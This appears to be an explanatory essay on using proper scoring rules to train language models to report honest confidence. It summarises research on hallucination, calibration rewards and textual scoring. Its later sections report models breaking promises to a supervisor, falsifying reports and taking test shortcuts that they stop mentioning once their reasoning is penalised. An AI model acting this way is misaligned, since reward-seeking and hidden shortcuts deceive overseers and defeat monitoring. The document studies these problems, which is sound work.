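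No published result yet separates what a model represents as true from what a judge would accept on questions that the researchers can't check themselves. The experiments with quirky models come closest to a controlled test, because the model gives a wrong answer and the researchers know the right one. A probe that recovers the right answer has not copied the model's output, but it may have found what a well-informed person would say, since that person would also be right on those questions. To distinguish this from what the model represents as true, researchers would need a question that a well-informed person gets wrong, but then they would have no label to compare with the probe's answer.

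Developers can approximate a question that no outcome will settle by deliberately weakening the judge. In a simulated vault, for example, they could record where the diamond really is but train a reporter only on labels from people who see the camera footage, then test it on thefts that fooled all of those people. A human simulator would call the diamond safe each time, while a direct translator would report the thefts. If reporters kept reporting the thefts with larger models and better-hidden thefts, developers would have some reason to trust a reporter's answer when nobody has kept a record. They would still be assuming that a model behaves the same way with a judge who can't see the diamond as with one who can't understand what happened to it.

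## Training language models to report their confidence

Many of the questions developers use to train language models, such as maths problems, have recorded answers. A developer can ask a model for an answer and a confidence, check the answer, and score the confidence with a strictly proper rule. She then uses the score to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that higher-scoring outputs become more likely, rather than paying the model.

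### From payments to gradients

A paid forecaster can work out her best report with algebra, but a language model is trained by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model produce several outputs for each question, scores them, and makes those that score above average more likely. Suppose the model's answers to some kind of question are right 70 percent of the time. Training pushes its stated confidence up after a right answer, because a higher confidence would have scored better, and down after a wrong one. Under the Brier score, these effects balance on average when the stated confidence is 0.7.

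Near that point, the signal is as weak as it was for the rain forecaster, who needed more than 1,300 days to detect the loss from reporting 0.75 instead of 0.7. A developer who compares those two confidences on the same answers also needs more than 1,300 answers. If she compares them on different answers, and the reward also includes a point for being right, she needs more than half a million answers at each confidence, because chance differences in how many answers are right hide the small difference in score. Reporting 1 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected score 36 times as much as reporting 0.75 does, so training should remove gross overconfidence long before it removes small errors.

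Training also need not produce a model that pursues a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can consistently earn high reward without reasoning about reward or having any concept of it. For example, a model might have learned to report 0.3 whenever a key fact is missing from the prompt. Such a model won't look for loopholes in the scoring rule, but there is also no particular reason to expect it to be calibrated on a new kind of question. Strict propriety determines which report has the highest expected score, but the model may have learned to give a different one.

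### What next-word training makes honest

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, and the loss they minimize is the log score with its sign reversed. Strict propriety therefore applies to the model's predictions of the text, whether or not the text is true. If 30 percent of the sentences in the collection that begin "The capital of Australia is" end with "Sydney", the best forecast gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3, although the capital is Canberra.

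*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows how this loss produces a form of calibration. The model gives some statements more than a chosen threshold probability. If the total probability of those statements differs from their share of the training text, the developer could reduce the loss by scaling all of their probabilities up or down together. Once training has fitted the model well, such scaling should reduce the loss very little. GPT-4's probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after next-word training, and less so after reinforcement learning.

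A model with an honest distribution over text can still make false claims, because it writes by drawing from that distribution. Suppose someone asks for an obscure person's birthday, and the model has learned only that people answer such questions with a date. It scores best by spreading its probability almost evenly over 365 dates. It then draws one and prints "30 September", without showing the reader that it gave that date a probability of only about 1/365.

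Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on errors. They imagine an even mixture of valid statements and random false ones, and use the model to sort them by calling a statement valid if its probability exceeds 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. The share of errors in what the model writes is then at least

2 × (share it sorts wrongly) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. If the facts follow no pattern and the training text never mentions them, the model can do little better than guess, so it sorts about half the statements wrongly. When V/E and δ are small, almost everything it writes about those facts is then false. For facts of this kind, the error rate should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays do, the model should get at least a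 fifth of birthdays wrong.

A developer can avoid these errors with a system that looks up known answers and otherwise replies "I don't know". The log score would penalize this system, though, because it models the text poorly.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess with even a 5 percent chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, a language model grades responses on a scale of 1 to 10, and it may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a falsehood. A developer who wants to top a leaderboard therefore has a reason to train her model to guess.

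Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. (The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

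This is equivalent to offering one ticket from the shop at the start of the report. Multiplying every score by 1 − t doesn't change the incentives, and answering then amounts to paying t dollars for a ticket that pays one dollar if the answer is right. The grader learns only whether the model's confidence is above t. To learn the confidence itself, she has to offer tickets at every price.

### Choosing both the answer and the confidence

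When a language model gives an answer and a confidence, it is forecasting whether its own answer is right. Unlike a rain forecaster, it can choose an easier event to forecast by changing its answer.

Suppose the reward is the negative of the Brier penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p, the expected reward is −p(1 − p). On a hard question, the best available answer might have a 20 percent chance of being right, for an expected reward of −0.16. If the model instead answers a question about a date with the name of a fruit and reports confidence 0, it gets exactly 0. The reward therefore favors a useless answer with honest confidence over the best available answer. The expert who steered a company towards a product that would predictably fail had the same incentive.

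Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the gap by adding a point for a right answer. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

a − (q − a)²

For any given answer, the best confidence is still q = p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The answer that is certain to be wrong still earns 0, while the answer with a 20 percent chance of being right now earns 0.04 on average. Othman and Sandholm's payment for product forecasts uses the same formula, the Brier payment minus a dollar for failure.

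Adding a point to the log score doesn't work. The expected reward for an honest confidence becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is about −0.30 when p is 0.2, while a surely wrong answer with confidence 0 still gets 0. The surely wrong answer wins whenever the best available one has less than about a 65 percent chance.

The point for correctness works like the earlier bonus for shipping a product on time, which was just large enough to stop the Brier curve from sloping downwards. The log curve steepens without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is enough for every question. Even with five points for correctness, an answer with a 1 percent chance of being correct has an expected score of −0.006. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus works for any proper rule with bounded scores.

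They warn that earlier projects left this loophole open by rewarding calibration alone, and that larger models might exploit it. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) still includes such a reward as a baseline. The reward is 1 minus the squared error of the model's stated uncertainty, so a wrong answer with a stated uncertainty of 1 receives the maximum reward.

### Results with a Brier term

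Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The model had to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state its confidence.

The researchers compared it with a model that they trained only to answer correctly and then asked for its confidence. They also tried adding a second model trained to judge the first one's answers. The table includes average results on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, common sense, science and maths. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

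| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Brier penalty | Calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | Brier penalty | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these rewards | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

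When the model was trained with the correctness reward alone, its Brier penalty equaled its error rate on HotpotQA and the other datasets, as it would for a model that always claimed certainty. The trained model's confidences were also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. Calibration is easier to achieve than telling good answers from bad ones, because a model with the same accuracy that always reported 0.62 would also be almost perfectly calibrated. That model's Brier penalty would be about 0.24. The trained model's was 0.21, so it could tell its good answers from its bad ones to some extent, but not very well. Its confidences were still useful. When the researchers sampled several answers to a question and weighted each answer's vote by its confidence,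 the winning answer was correct more often than under a simple majority vote.

On the other sets, the calibration error was still 21 percentage points, less than half that of the model trained only on correctness but far too large for anyone who needs to rely on a stated probability. When the researchers sampled several different answers to the same question, the confidences often added up to more than 1, although only one answer could be right.

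Training on 15,000 maths problems gave similar results. The calibration error on maths fell from 0.26 with the correctness reward to 0.10 with the Brier term, and accuracy barely changed. On other subjects, the calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.25. First training on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by a stronger model reduced that error further, to 0.18, but accuracy on those subjects dropped to 43.8 percent, below the 47.8 percent the model scored before training.

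Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When the researchers gave the correctness-only model the same instructions to analyse its doubts, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the Brier-trained model to skip the analysis, its error was still only 0.09. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward but also draws on confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.

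In these experiments, a model's reported confidence is a forecast of whether its answer will be marked right. For HotpotQA, the researchers marked an answer right only if its text matched the answer key exactly. Suppose a model's answer has a 0.9 chance of being true, but a third of true answers are worded differently from the key. The model then gets the best expected score by reporting 0.6 rather than 0.9. The gap between being true and being marked right is smaller in maths, where software can check whether two expressions are equal.

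### Scoring answers in prose

People usually express doubt in words, so a developer might want to reward an honest paragraph rather than a number. Asking a language model to grade the paragraph is easy but encourages fabrication. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Wu and Hartline in which a language model graded students' reviews of classmates' homework, and students could raise their expected scores by making up comments.

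In Wu and Hartline's alternative, the language model only reads the reviews, and a formula scores them. The model first summarizes the instructor's reviews as a list of points, such as "the base case of the proof is correct". It then records whether the student's review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it. The formula applies a proper scoring rule to each point. If the student doesn't mention a point, the formula treats that as a report of the prior, which is the share of past homework for which the point was true.

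Suppose 80 percent of base cases are correct, and a student hasn't checked the one she is reviewing. If her review doesn't mention it, the formula uses 0.8 as her probability that it is correct, and she expects 84 cents from a one-dollar Brier payment. If she writes that the base case is correct, she expects 80 cents. So she has a reason to leave out praise she can't support, even though it would make her review look more thorough.

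Many proper rules would discourage such fabrication, and some give grades that instructors find strange. Lu and colleagues therefore search for the proper rule whose scores are closest to the instructors' own grades for the reviews. On peer-grading data, their rule matched those grades better than the earlier method did, with a smaller squared error and a higher correlation. A proper rule can therefore resemble ordinary grading, but the experiment didn't test whether students become more honest. The incentive for honesty rests on a mathematical proof, which assumes that the language model reads each review correctly. The version they tested also assumes that students either know a point or have no information about it. To reward a phrase such as "probably correct", a developer would need a reliable way to turn it into a number.

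### What models learn about their graders

A model that gets high scores for honesty may have learned to be honest, or to do whatever its grader rewards. Either way, its behaviour looks the same as long as the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished these possibilities by changing what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

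The researchers then gave the copies a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool, but couldn't finish without using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before reading any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion changed little. It almost stopped breaking the promise when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In a second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports, the late version was again much more sensitive than the early one to what the grader rewarded.

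Later versions may simply absorb documents better. To check this, the researchers tested coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on which the grader's preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional European law. The grader's influence grew during training, while the outcomes of conflicts between the other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on software tests, the shift towards the grader's preference on one style choice averaged 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model.

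This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader, but it comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The method also made mistakes when the researchers tested it on models with known loyalties. On three of four tests, it scored a model trained to please users as leaning slightly towards the grader, perhaps because that training hadn't fully worked.

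Nobody asked these models for probabilities or scored them with a proper scoring rule, so the experiment doesn't measure whether their confidences are honest. The results do suggest that, for a model like the late version, a proper score would make reporting honest probabilities the best strategy only when the model predicts that the grader will check answers against outcomes. If it predicts that a human judge will decide, its best strategy is to act as a human simulator. If it predicts that nobody will grade the answer, the score gives it no reason to be honest.

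Adding confidence scores to more kinds of tasks may not solve this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for which traits become more common during training. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks, such as finding out what the grader rewards.

### Penalizing admissions

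Developers often read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it took a shortcut, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

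If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, so a developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

In a similar run where the penalty could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end of training as at the start. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts. It doesn't show that the model was deliberately hiding anything, because training can make a phrase less likely without giving the model a reason to avoid it. It is also unclear whether the penalty caused any of the rise in shortcuts, which might have become more common anyway as the model got better at earning reward. Dragan and Popa (2026),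 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

The penalty lowered the reward for admitting a shortcut, whether or not the admission was true. Damani and colleagues' reward, by contrast, gives more for a low confidence than a high one when the grader marks the answer wrong. But this encourages a model to admit only that its answer might fail. Suppose a shortcut has a 99 percent chance of passing the tests and a real solution has an 80 percent chance. If the model reports its confidence honestly, the expected reward is 0.98 for the shortcut and 0.64 for the real solution. The model therefore earns the most by taking the shortcut and accurately reporting that it is 99 percent sure of passing.
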